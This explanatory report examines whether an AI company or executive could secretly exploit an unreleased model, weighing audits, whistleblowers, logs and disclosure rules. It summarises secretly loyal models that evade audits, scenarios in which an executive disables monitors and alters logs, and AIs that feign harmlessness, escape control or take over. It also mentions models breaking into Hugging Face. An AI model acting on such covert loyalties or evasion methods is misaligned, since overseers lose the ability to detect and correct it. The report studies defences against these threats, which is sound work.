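*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes a controlled study in which testers who could only question a model mostly missed a secret loyalty the researchers had planted, while checks of the training data detected it. Auditors could therefore easily miss a secret loyalty if an executive only lets them talk to the finished model.

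*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) lists company executives among the people a secretly loyal model might serve. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (Banerjee, 2026) explains that executives are particularly well placed to create one because they can access the training systems, use models that haven't had refusal training and get around monitoring. They will also be among the last people whose jobs AI takes over.

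Planting a sophisticated loyalty in a leading model would currently take a lot of technical work, which other staff would probably notice. Davidson and colleagues expect this to change once AI does most AI research, because an executive could have AI agents do the work. Each loyal model could then help make its successors loyal, including any that the developer sold to armed forces.

Banerjee nonetheless thinks secret loyalties should be easier to defend against than harmful goals that models develop by accident. Testers would need to check for loyalty to only a small number of people, about 25 of high priority and perhaps 500 to 2,000 if the list includes everyone with access to the training systems. Companies and governments could also compare models from several developers, since one person is unlikely to have compromised them all. Someone has to tell the AI agents to plant the loyalty,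 so investigators could look for that instruction in chat logs.

These defences are weakest against a chief executive. A test for loyalty to the chief executive is useful only if someone is free to run it and report the result, and the logs only if the chief executive can't alter them. Banerjee also thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead, which would leave no equally capable model to compare with its own.

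### Who else could check?

Boards can dismiss a chief executive, but they rely on managers for most of what they know about the company. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, has said that the board learned from Twitter about ChatGPT's release in 2022. A board that isn't told about a public launch could easily miss private use of an unreleased model.

Security staff may notice an unusual login or a model running where it shouldn't, but they also deal with many false alarms. Two weeks before its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI received an alert about them and let the test continue. In a deliberate scheme, the executive giving the orders might also decide whether to investigate an alert.

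Davidson and colleagues therefore want security rules that bind even the most senior people. Different teams would control different stages of training, and more than one person would review all the code. The company would also store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the model's weights, and it changes if anyone alters them. But these rules would slow the company down, and the executives they restrict would usually decide whether to adopt them.

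Outside auditors don't work for the chief executive, and observers like them can limit harm. Purcell, Köbis and colleagues had people instruct human or AI agents in a game where dishonest reports could cost a charity money (*Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*). They found that third parties who could report misconduct reduced the harm. But an auditor of an AI company usually sees only what the company agrees to share and may not be able to publish all of it, as METR found at Anthropic.

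Employees can tell auditors what the company leaves out, but may risk their jobs by doing so. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

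The researchers disagree. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers say he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also fear that the company's statements about the dismissals have discouraged others from disagreeing openly.

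Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared. Neither side has suggested that the dispute concerned a covert use of a model. But colleagues who don't know what OpenAI allows them to share may now tell auditors less than they could. That would lower p in Grimes's formula, even if the company had acted properly.

Staff who own shares have another reason to keep quiet, because a scandal could cost them a lot of money. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it.

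### What the law protects

US federal law mostly protects people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a listed company can't punish employees for reporting suspected securities fraud to a manager or a federal agency. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when it listed its shares, but the act generally doesn't cover private companies such as OpenAI. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 covers private companies too, and lets the SEC pay large rewards, but only to people who report to the SEC. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would also protect employees who report serious dangers from AI, even if the company has broken no law.

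Since January 2026, California's law SB 53 has protected certain employees of frontier developers who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". They can report it to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. Large developers must also provide a way to report anonymously within the company.

California's SB 53 protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It also counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. An accountant who discovered that the company was quietly trading on its model's forecasts would meet neither condition. An older Californian law protects all employees, but only if they have good reason to believe that the company is breaking the law.

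Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. An employer that punishes a whistleblower has to prove that it acted for a reason other than the report. The directive would probably do little to protect an engineer who works for a US developer in San Francisco.

An employee who reported a plan to hack a rival would therefore have good legal protection in most of these places. One who told a journalist that the company had a far stronger model than anyone realised might have none, which may be why Mills's sources at Anthropic and OpenAI stayed anonymous. It is less clear whether an employee who talked to METR would be protected, because METR is a private organisation and the US laws mainly protect reports to officials or to people inside the company.

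### Records that agents leave

Replacing people with AI agents removes witnesses, but Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. The evidence can also be better, because a log can preserve the exact words an executive typed, the time, and everything the agent did next, while a human witness may misremember the same conversation or have a reason to lie about it.

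Reviewing even a small sample of the logs could expose a scheme. Suppose a scheme takes 300 conversations with agents, and an independent reviewer reads a random 1% of all the company's conversations. The reviewer has a 95% chance of reading at least one from the scheme. If the reviewer recognises only one in ten of the scheme's conversations as suspicious, the chance of discovering it is still about 26%. By comparison, the chance that one of five people exposes it within four months is about 2%. AI reviewers could read every conversation, as long as they weren't loyal to the executive.

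Companies have reasons not to keep such records. Davidson and colleagues point out that a court could demand the logs and use them against the company, so its lawyers may advise keeping fewer. An executive might also ask for an exemption from logging, perhaps to protect sensitive negotiations.

An auditor or another independent body could hold copies of the logs, or just their digital fingerprints if the contents were too sensitive. With the fingerprints, the auditor could detect that someone had altered a log, but couldn't recover the original. The fingerprints also wouldn't help if the executive had used a copy of the model that kept no log, so the auditor would need to know where every copy of the model was running and how much computing power it used.

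## Would existing disclosure rules reveal what was happening?

A developer that bought shares, lobbied lawmakers or took over other businesses would often have to file reports about it. Those reports could reveal a secret scheme even if nobody inside the company spoke up, although the rules requiring them have nothing to do with unreleased AI models.

Existing disclosure rules would probably reveal much of what the developer did, though some of it only after a four-month lead had ended. They would rarely reveal that a hidden model was involved, because the forms mostly cover who acted and what they bought, not how they made the decision. A few newer laws require developers to report on internal models, but those laws focus on catastrophic risks, and officials keep most of the reports confidential.

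### Share purchases and trading

| Report | Who must file | Usual delay | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 13D or 13G | Anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of a listed company's voting shares | 5 business days | Everyone |
| Form 13F | Companies and fund managers with at least $100 million in US-listed shares | 45 days after the quarter ends, but much longer the first time | Everyone |
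| Form 13H | Anyone who trades 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a month | About 10 days | The SEC |
| Annual report | Listed companies | 60 to 90 days after the year ends | Everyone |

The SEC's *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023) shortened the deadlines for reporting stakes above 5%, and the National Law Review gives the current Schedule 13D deadline as five business days. The buyer must state on Schedule 13D why it wants the shares and where the money came from. A developer could truthfully answer that it was investing its own cash. Passive investors can file the shorter Schedule 13G. A buyer that stops at 4.9% files neither, and it can hold stakes of that size in any number of companies.

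Form 13F adds up an investor's holdings across companies, so it would reveal a developer's many small stakes. Companies that invest their own money must file it, and a parent company must count shares that its subsidiaries manage, according to the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* (2026). The form lists each holding, with the number of shares and their value at the end of the quarter. Investors read these reports closely. When Nvidia's filing in February 2024 revealed a small stake in the voice-recognition company SoundHound AI, SoundHound's shares rose by more than half in a day.

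But a company that passes $100 million at the end of January doesn't have to file its first report until the following February. By then, a lead that began on New Year's Day would have been over for nine months. The form also leaves out anything the company sold before the quarter ended, as well as currencies, most bonds and short sales, so a developer that shorted software companies before a product launch would not have to list those bets. The SEC adopted a separate rule on large short positions in 2023 but has repeatedly postponed it. An executive who manages only their own money doesn't have to file Form 13F.

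Form 13H is faster and harder to avoid. The thresholds in the table come from the SEC's *Large Trader Reporting* (2011). The imaginary forecaster whose best order was $250 million would exceed them with a single trade. According to Firstrade's *Large Trader Reporting Requirement*, the SEC assigns each large trader an identification number, which the trader must give to all its brokers. Splitting orders among several brokers therefore wouldn't hide the overall pattern from the SEC. But the agency would still have to notice that the trades were unusually successful, and traders don't have to explain why on Form 13H.

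A listed developer's annual report gives its total research spending, its main risks and any trading profits large enough to matter to investors. It doesn't have to list internal models. Disclosures made under securities rules can still hint at them, such as the warning in Anthropic's prospectus that AI might soon dramatically speed up its progress.

Developers may have to file some of these reports less often or not at all. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting listed companies report twice a year instead of quarterly, according to RegAlert's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026). A trading profit from January could then first appear in mid-August instead of mid-May. US regulators have also proposed raising the threshold for Form PF, a confidential report on private investment funds, from $150 million to $1 billion (Mayer Brown, 2026).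 A developer trading through a $900 million fund would then no longer have to file it.

### Lobbying and public campaigns

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a company with its own lobbyists must register if it expects to spend more than $16,000 on federal lobbying in a quarter. An outside firm must register for any client that pays it more than $3,500. Both have 45 days to register and must then report within 20 days of the end of each quarter. Anyone can read the reports online.

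A lobbying report lists the lobbyists, the bills they worked on, and the agencies or houses of Congress they contacted, but not the officials they met or what they said. People don't count as lobbyists if lobbying takes up less than a fifth of their work for a client, so a chief executive can usually meet lawmakers without appearing in the report. A company whose unreleased model planned its whole strategy would file the same form as one whose staff did the planning. The spending total would also be a worse guide to the effort involved, because a model might do drafting that would take staff weeks for a few dollars.

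The Lobbying Disclosure Act covers contacts with officials but not appeals to the public. A developer would not have to register as a lobbyist to pay for thousands of advertisements urging people to call their senators. In 2007 the Senate voted to remove a provision on paid grassroots campaigns from a lobbying bill. Companies that calculate their lobbying costs under tax law include grassroots spending, but only as part of a single reported total. Some states, including Washington, require separate reports on such campaigns.

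Television advertising is better documented. US stations must post online who paid for advertisements about national legislation, along with the names of the sponsor's directors or senior officers. But if the sponsor is a non-profit, its donors can usually stay anonymous. The rule doesn't cover advertisements on social media.

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 is broader because it covers attempts to influence the US public as well as officials. People who do this for a foreign government, party or company generally have 10 days to register with the Justice Department, and the registrations are public. A US developer promoting its own interests has no foreign client to declare. It might have to register if it campaigned in Washington for a Gulf state in return for a data centre, although the act exempts some commercial and lobbying work.

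The European Union's transparency register also covers grassroots campaigns. Organisations must register before they can meet European commissioners, and they publish an estimate of their yearly lobbying costs. A developer's entry could show that it had spent several million euros trying to influence EU laws, but not that an unreleased model had chosen the arguments.

### Mergers

Buying a company attracts much more scrutiny than lobbying does. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before a large purchase and then wait, usually for 30 days. In 2026 the requirement generally applies only to deals worth more than $133.9 million, according to Bracewell's *FTC Announces HSR Notification Threshold and Filing Fee Increases for 2026*. For deals worth up to $535.5 million, one side must also typically have at least $267.8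 million in assets or sales and the other at least $26.8 million.

The act can catch shareholdings that the 5% rule misses. A 4.9% stake is worth more than $133.9 million if the company is worth more than about $2.7 billion. Investors who hold up to 10% of a company are exempt if they bought the shares solely as an investment, but the agencies have long taken the view that a competitor usually can't claim this exemption.

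Even the standard form requires companies to submit studies that their directors or officers used to judge how a deal would affect competition. If a memo to the board said that an unreleased model would soon let the developer replace the target's engineers, the agencies could receive it. This is an important exception, since filings generally record actions and owners. But the agencies would learn about the model by accident, and only if somebody had written about it. The law also requires them to keep the filing confidential.

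An expanded form took effect in February 2025. Companies had to explain why they were making a deal and describe products that overlapped, including some still in development. A developer buying a design company might have had to mention a design tool it was about to launch, but not a general model it used only internally. A federal court in Texas struck down the new form on February 12, 2026, and an appeals court refused to reinstate it while the FTC appealed.

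The agencies have gone back to the old form, which the FTC considers insufficient for modern deals. In May they asked the court to pause the appeal until the end of the year while they worked on new rules, according to *HSR Update* (Cernak, 2026). DLA Piper (2026) expects the old form to stay in use for a long time, even after the agencies publish a proposal.

In the FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026), the agencies are considering questions about foreign investors and sales to the military for a new form. They also ask what it would cost companies to say whether they used AI to prepare their merger paperwork, but they don't propose asking whether a company used AI to choose what to buy.

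The European Commission reviews deals between companies with large sales. Under the main test, their combined worldwide sales must exceed €5 billion, and at least two of them must each have more than €250 million of sales in the EU. The Commission announces the filing publicly and has 25 working days for an initial review. A start-up with few customers would fall far below the €250 million threshold, whatever the buyer paid for it.

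### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

A company can get most of what it wants from a start-up without buying it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI developer, and licensed its models. Microsoft agreed to pay about $650 million, according to a Reuters report quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement*. Inflection used the licensing fee to give some investors 1.5 times what they had put in, much as if Microsoft had bought the company.

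European authorities disagreed about whether they could act. Britain's competition authority treated the deal as a merger and approved it. Germany's also considered it a merger but found that Inflection had too little business in Germany for a review. The European Commission also considered it a merger, but closed the matter after an EU court ruling in another case led national governments to withdraw their requests for an investigation.

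The best-known recent case is Nvidia's deal with Groq, a company that designs chips for running AI models. On December 24, 2025, Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology and hire its founder and other senior staff. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) values the deal at $17 billion, while a letter to Nvidia from Senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) puts it at $20 billion. Two days after the news broke, Nvidia had not issued a press release or made a regulatory filing, according to CNBC's *Nvidia-Groq deal is structured to keep ‘fiction of competition alive’*.

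A non-exclusive licence leaves the start-up free to license its technology to others, so formally nobody has taken control of it. The FTC and the Justice Department warn that such deals can leave a start-up "intact but not competitively viable". Groq lost its founder and senior engineers, and has since been raising $650 million to rebuild. Nvidia says its deal with Groq promotes innovation and benefits consumers. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* describes a similar arrangement, with Nvidia paying the AI company Poolside $6 billion and hiring 109 of its staff.

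The Justice Department opened an inquiry soon after the Groq announcement and has formally requested information from Nvidia. The inquiry was still open in September 2026, more than eight months later. Investigators could seek fines if they find wrongdoing. They are unlikely to make Nvidia undo the deal, according to The Next Web. In March the FTC's top antitrust official said such arrangements appear designed solely to avoid merger reporting (Koenig 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*).

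This kind of deal would suit a developer with a short lead, because the developer could bring in people who know an industry without a 30-day wait. The agencies can investigate deals that didn't have to be reported to them, but they start with whatever is in the press, and investigating takes time. By the time they demanded documents, the developer might already have put its unreleased model on sale.

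### One developer and three sets of rules

Suppose a listed US developer gains a four-month lead on January 1. It has never held many shares in other listed companies. In January it uses its unreleased model to pick 20 software companies worth $2 billion each, and buys 4.9% of each. The stakes cost $98 million each, or $1.96 billion in total.

In February the developer pays $1 billion for a non-exclusive licence to a robotics start-up's designs and hires most of the start-up's engineers. In March it gives $50 million to a non-profit group, which runs advertisements supporting a bill to speed up permits for data centres. The model plans the campaign and writes the scripts. The developer's lobbyists, who are already registered, also work on the bill.

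| When | What the record would show | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-January | The developer trades in large amounts | The SEC |
| February | It has licensed designs and hired engineers | Everyone, if either company announces the deal |
| March | The non-profit group is buying television advertisements | Anyone who searches the stations' files |
| April 20 | The developer's lobbyists worked on the bill | Everyone |
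| April 30 | *The lead ends* | |
| Mid-May | The developer's total investments and spending for the first quarter | Everyone |
| Later, if officials ask | The terms of the robotics deal and the reasons for it | The FTC or the Justice Department |
| February 14 of the next year | The US-listed shares it held on December 31 | Everyone |

The developer never has to file a 5% report or a merger notification. If it sells all 20 stakes before December, it still has to file its first Form 13F, but the form won't list any of them, so the public might never learn which companies it had bought into. Journalists could connect the advertisements with the bill fairly quickly, but they would struggle to prove who had paid the non-profit group.

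The SEC, the antitrust agencies and the offices that collect lobbying reports would each have some of the relevant records, but none is responsible for combining them. Even someone who had all the records could tell only that an ambitious technology company was buying shares, hiring engineers and campaigning for a law it favored, but not that a model had planned all three.

The merger documents could be an exception if the antitrust agencies demanded them. They would reveal less if the developer's executives had never written down why the robotics designs were suddenly so valuable. But if AI agents had prepared the deal, their logs might contain the reasons, and investigators could demand the logs too.

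### Laws that ask about internal models

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act go further than these older rules because they require some developers to assess the dangers of their own models.

| Law | What officials get about internal use | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Regular summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, usually quarterly, and reports of serious incidents within 15 days | The company's general safety framework |
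| New York's RAISE Act | Similar summaries, and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | The company's general safety framework |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The safety framework and reports of serious incidents | Little about a model that stays internal |

Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also requires large developers to register with the state every two years, so officials will at least know which companies to watch. Both state laws require developers to review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines the term. A developer could therefore argue that ten executives consulting a model about investments didn't amount to extensive use.

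Officials receive summaries of the assessments without the test results behind them, and they have no independent way to check the summaries. SB 53 and RAISE require more detailed public reports only when a developer makes a model available to outsiders. A model that stays internal therefore gets less public scrutiny under these laws, even if it is stronger than any model on sale.

SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Sam McCandlish has said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 each used fewer than that. The law counts later training as well as the original run, so his figures may not match its definition exactly. But an unreleased model could be among the strongest in the world and still fall below the threshold.

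It is unclear how far European law applies to unreleased models. The AI Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", which seems to include internal deployment. But its rules for general-purpose models apply when a company places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper think most internal models would still be covered, because an explanatory passage in the act treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Pistillo (2026) calls the matter "an open question" in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*.

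The EU's AI Act exempts AI built and used only for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that this exemption shouldn't cover a company using AI to develop its next commercial model, but the boundary is untested. Even if the act applies, the code of practice requires the most detailed reports only when a developer places a model on the market. Until then, the EU's AI Office would mainly see a general description of the company's safety procedures and reports of any serious incidents.

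None of these laws would require the developer with 20 shareholdings to disclose them, because buying shares, hiring engineers and running advertisements aren't catastrophic risks, even if the company does them unusually well. Its quarterly summary to California might still suggest that it had a much stronger model than the one on sale. State officials could then be the only people in government who knew about the model during the four months, and they would have no reason to look at the developer's trades.

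### Could regulators share what they know?

The law already provides some ways to connect these records. California can pass developers' safety reports to federal agencies, and New York can send them to other government bodies. Some companies that supply the US military must give the Pentagon a copy of their merger filings, and the FTC is asking whether more of these companies should let the FTC share information with the Pentagon. The SEC and the antitrust agencies could use a similar arrangement to learn which companies had strong unreleased models.

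Sharing the records would greatly reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose the SEC monitors 5,000 large traders, and one of them is using a hidden model. A test that looks only for unusually good results has a 50% chance of flagging that trader and a 1% chance of flagging each of the others by luck. The test would produce about 50 false alarms, so a flagged trader would have only about a 1% chance of being the one using the hidden model.

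If the SEC knew that the hidden model had to belong to one of ten AI developers, it could apply the test only to them. The expected number of false alarms would fall to 0.09, and a flagged developer would have about an 85% chance of being the one using the hidden model. This depends on one of the ten using such a model. If the SEC had no reason to suspect any of them, most flags would still be false.

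Regulators could also require more reports. Kwon and Casper suggest applying AI rules to any internal system that does important work for a company, whatever the company calls it. Officials would have to rely on the developer to describe that work honestly. They could instead set a limit on the computing power a model uses while running, which would be easier to check. But choosing shares or planning a campaign might need very little computing power, so the limit could miss those uses.

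A proposed US law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. Its main penalty falls on developers that release a model without cooperating, so that penalty wouldn't deter a developer that kept its model internal. The department would also need to know which developer to ask.

State attorneys general want merger rules to require advance disclosure of deals in which a company hires another company's staff and licenses its technology, according to Haynes Boone's *HSR Update Status Quo While Agencies Consider New Premerger Rules*. Congress could also require lobbying reports to cover grassroots campaigns. Both changes would help reveal what the hypothetical developer had done, but it still wouldn't have to disclose anything about its model unless the forms required it.

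Extra reporting can be expensive. The FTC estimated that its expanded merger form would take an average of 68 more hours to prepare, according to Engine's *The FTC and DOJ Want to Rewrite Merger Filing Rules*. Companies made more than 3,000 filings while the form was in force. At that average, they would have spent more than 200,000 extra hours, which would cost about $100 million at $500 an hour. The Texas court struck the form down because the FTC hadn't justified the added burden. The International Center for Law & Economics warns that a new rule with the same requirements would be just as vulnerable in court unless the agencies had more evidence to support it.

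A question aimed only at frontier developers would avoid most of that burden, since there are few of them. Rules on staff-and-licence deals are harder to limit because companies routinely license software and hire from one another. Davis Polk's *Antitrust agencies request public comment new changes HSR form and reporting* (2026) warns against rules that would bring in many filings about ordinary business. A rule that applied only when one company both licensed a start-up's main technology and hired much of its staff would catch fewer ordinary deals, but companies could design their deals to fall just outside it.

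Commercial secrecy is a more serious objection to asking developers about unreleased models. A report on what an unreleased model can do would be valuable to rivals and could move share prices. Officials who read it would know something other investors didn't. Combining such reports with trading records and merger plans would also create an obvious target for hackers.

Kwon and Casper reply that banking, nuclear and drug regulators already handle sensitive information while protecting it from competitors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps inspectors at nuclear plants. Inspectors at an AI developer could examine its records on site, so nobody would have to copy them all into one database. The inspectors would need enough technical skill to understand what they found, and permission to ask about uses of AI, such as trading and lobbying, that no AI safety law now covers.

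## What do published scenarios show, and are they believable?

Several writers have imagined how a developer, or an AI, might use hidden abilities to gain power if nobody stopped it. Their scenarios combine business, inventions, persuasion and government contracts, and end with a person, a company or an AI in control of a country or the world. Readers can judge each scenario as an argument by checking whether each step follows from the earlier ones.

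In the best-known early scenario, a small team earns money in secret and buys influence with it. In later ones, the leaders of an AI company gain power through institutions that already depend on its models. The later scenarios fit the events of 2026 better, but the most detailed one requires successive generations of models to stay secretly loyal to one person, which nobody has demonstrated.

### A secret business empire

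The pattern goes back at least to *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of one chapter, divides Bostrom's takeover scenario into four phases. Researchers build an AI that can help improve itself. The AI takes over that work and becomes far more capable. It then prepares covertly by making a long-term plan, pretending to be harmless and, if necessary, escaping human control. Finally, it acts openly, perhaps first killing people so that they can't resist.

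Bostrom lists abilities that would help such an AI, including hacking, social manipulation, inventing technology and making money. He counts an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation, which is a far larger advantage than a few months' lead. In his story the AI does the hiding, while in later writers' stories people often do it.

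*Life 3.0* (2017), by MIT professor Max Tegmark, opens with the story of the Omega Team, which Nautilus reprinted as *The Last Invention of Man*. The Omegas are a research group inside an AI company, and most of their colleagues think the group is decades from success. One Friday morning the Omegas start Prometheus, an AI that specialises in programming other AI systems. By nightfall it has redesigned itself several times and is ready to earn money.

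The Omegas start on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small online tasks, where they have already opened thousands of accounts under fake names. Every dollar they spend on cloud computing brings in more than two, and customers pay after about eight hours, so the money doubles three times a day. The Omegas stop at about $1 million a day because earning more would attract attention.

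They consider making a fortune on the stock market but expect to earn more by selling products. They also reject computer games, because Prometheus's code would have to run on customers' machines, where the AI might escape or a curious player might discover it. They choose animated films and series, which don't need actors. Their new media company claims to buy its programmes from small studios in places few journalists will visit, such as Yakutsk in Siberia.

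The company overtakes Netflix in two months and earns more than $100 million a day after three months. Its success makes people wonder whether it has a powerful AI, and the secret comes closest to getting out at this point. The Omegas respond with a disinformation campaign and hire real screenwriters who know nothing about Prometheus.

Over the next few years, shell companies build data centres and patent Prometheus's inventions. Engineers develop new computer chips from research reports that supposedly come from colleagues at other sites. Investment firms' trading algorithms stop working. Free news channels win viewers' trust and, about two years after Prometheus's launch, start promoting policies that weaken national governments. Eventually an alliance of Omega companies takes over most of what governments used to do.

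Many of these deceptions are believable individually, but the Omegas need all of them to work for years. Thousands of employees have to believe that somebody else is doing the creative work, and tax officials, competitors and spies have to fail to notice that the companies share an owner. The Omegas' competitors have reason to fight back even if they never learn about Prometheus. A commenter in the *Superintelligence* reading group argued that if one trader came to dominate the stock market, the world would close the market.

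### A company that outsiders cannot see into

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation Apollo Research, describes a developer that uses its best model to speed up its own AI research. The example assumes that better algorithms normally cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year. With the model's help, the developer cuts it to a ninth in a year, so it makes a year's normal progress in six months.

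This doubles the rate of progress, though they call it a tripling. At three times the normal pace, the computing power needed would fall to a twenty-seventh in a year, and a year's progress would take four months. A doubling is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026.

Because this progress comes from software, outsiders would not see a rush to buy chips or build data centres. The developer could then use its AI workforce to outcompete human companies in almost any industry, faster than regulators could respond. It might gain political power without anyone planning it, as a government came to rely on its systems and advice. Or an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access might use the model for their own ends. It could help them manipulate officials and the public and eventually attempt a coup, through secret loyalties or by hacking military systems.

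The scenario is better at explaining how a developer could hide its research than how it could hide what it did next. Regulators would notice one company winning in every industry, though they might not know why. Running a huge AI workforce also takes computing power that the developer would otherwise sell to customers, so investors might ask how it was being used.

### When the government already knows

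*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario about a fictional American developer called OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In January 2027 OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2, a model that triples the speed of the company's research on algorithms. Only the team working on it, OpenBrain's leaders and security staff, a few dozen US officials, and Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do.

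OpenBrain shows the model to the US government because the government is almost the only organisation that could stop it, and might find out anyway. China steals the model in February. Britain has an agreement to see OpenBrain's models before deployment, but OpenBrain counts only release to outsiders as deployment, so it tells the British nothing about this model.

OpenBrain gains power mainly through its relationship with the government. When its American rivals call for rules to slow it down, it already has the president's support. Officials draw up plans to give it the rivals' data centres, which would raise its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.

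The secret lasts about nine months. In July the rivals release models nearly as good as the one OpenBrain had in January, and OpenBrain responds by releasing a smaller version of its latest model. In October a whistleblower gives *The New York Times* a memo warning that Agent-4, a much stronger model, may be working against the company. Congress demands testimony, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders.

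The story then splits into two endings. In one, AIs with goals of their own take over. In the other, OpenBrain solves that problem, and the committee ends up in control because it decides what goals the AIs have. One of the scenario's writers told Lawfare that the committee includes chief executives and the president, so government intervention in this ending changes who holds power but still leaves it with very few people.

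### A chief executive with loyal models

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Alex Kastner, AI Futures Project, 2025) starts from the same story, but OpenBrain's chief executive acts before the government does. In July 2027, he fears that officials will push him aside, so he asks a helpful-only model, running without monitoring or logs, whether he could make the company's other models loyal to him. It replies that this is probably possible if someone turns off certain monitors, changes some logs and gives it access to the right databases and computers.

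In August the executive pretends to be investigating spies, and a few compliant employees give him the permissions he lacks. Copies of the model then retrain OpenBrain's AIs on corrupted data, so that Agent-4 appears to follow the company's rules but serves him. When the government sets up its Oversight Committee, Agent-4 talks the members out of taking more control. It also makes its successor, Agent-5, loyal to him.

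In 2028 Agent-5 and the committee persuade the government to merge all the American projects, supposedly to stay ahead of China. The rivals' chief executives distrust OpenBrain's leader and insist on testing Agent-5 for hidden loyalties, but it evades detection. It then writes the leader's speeches, favours him on social media and puts hidden flaws in autonomous weapons. One of his allies wins the presidency, and he rules from behind the scenes without ever having to use the weapons.

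The plot is easiest to expose in August, when several employees know that their boss wanted unusual access and someone could notice that the monitors are off. Kastner identifies OpenBrain's weak security as crucial, and a rule requiring independent people to approve changes to access and monitoring might have stopped the boss.

The rivals' tests are the other weak point. Lamerton and Roger's experiment suggests that rivals who could examine an unaltered copy of OpenBrain's training records would have a much better chance than Kastner gives them. Agent-5 might have falsified the records by then, so someone outside the company would need to have kept a copy.

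Kastner also acknowledges a tension in the story, which requires developers to be good enough at training models to give them exactly the goals they want, yet so bad at checking those goals that nobody notices the wrong ones. The executive can't check them either, so he can't tell a model that is loyal to him from one that is using him and will later turn on him. Kastner suggests that this risk might deter some people from trying.

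### What the scenarios assume

| Scenario | Rivals | Speed of progress | Do the AIs obey? | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omega Team | None is close | Superhuman at AI programming within a day | Yes, though the team keeps Prometheus offline | Lose power without understanding why |
| Stix and colleagues | Fall further behind | A year's progress in six months, then faster | Yes, in the version about human power | Don't know what the company has |
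| *AI 2027* | 3–9 months behind, and China steals a model | A year's progress on algorithms every week by September 2027 | In only one of the two endings | Learn early and later share control |
| Kastner | 3–6 months behind, until the government merges them | As in *AI 2027* | Yes, but they obey one person | Share control too late |

Every scenario has a single leader, but the later ones need a much smaller lead because they assume very fast progress. If a company makes a year's progress every week, a three-month lead equals 13 years of progress at the old pace.

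The scenarios also differ in how strongly outsiders react. The Omegas' leader warns them that governments would kidnap them to get the code, but no government in the story tries. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that if the United States were about to gain an overwhelming military advantage, China might use force to prevent it. Kastner's executive instead shares power with China. *AI 2027* includes theft, sabotage and talk of attacking data centres.

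### Why the later scenarios need less secret money

AI developers no longer need a secret source of income. The Omegas' media company earned just over $100 million a day, while Anthropic earned about $183 million a day in the third quarter of 2026 by selling access to its models. *AI 2027* also set revenue too low. It gave OpenBrain $35 billion for all of 2026, and Anthropic made almost half of that in one quarter.

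A shorter scheme is also easier to hide. The Omegas have to run fake businesses for years, while Kastner's executive has to hide one episode of retraining. After that, the government, the army and the public spread his influence themselves by adopting his company's models. He still relies on those models to keep hiding their loyalty, but he doesn't need thousands of employees to believe a false story.

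Institutions also become easier targets as they hand more work to AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that people with secret access to frontier models could use them to persuade key decision-makers, and that automating important government functions could reduce the number of people whose cooperation a takeover requires.

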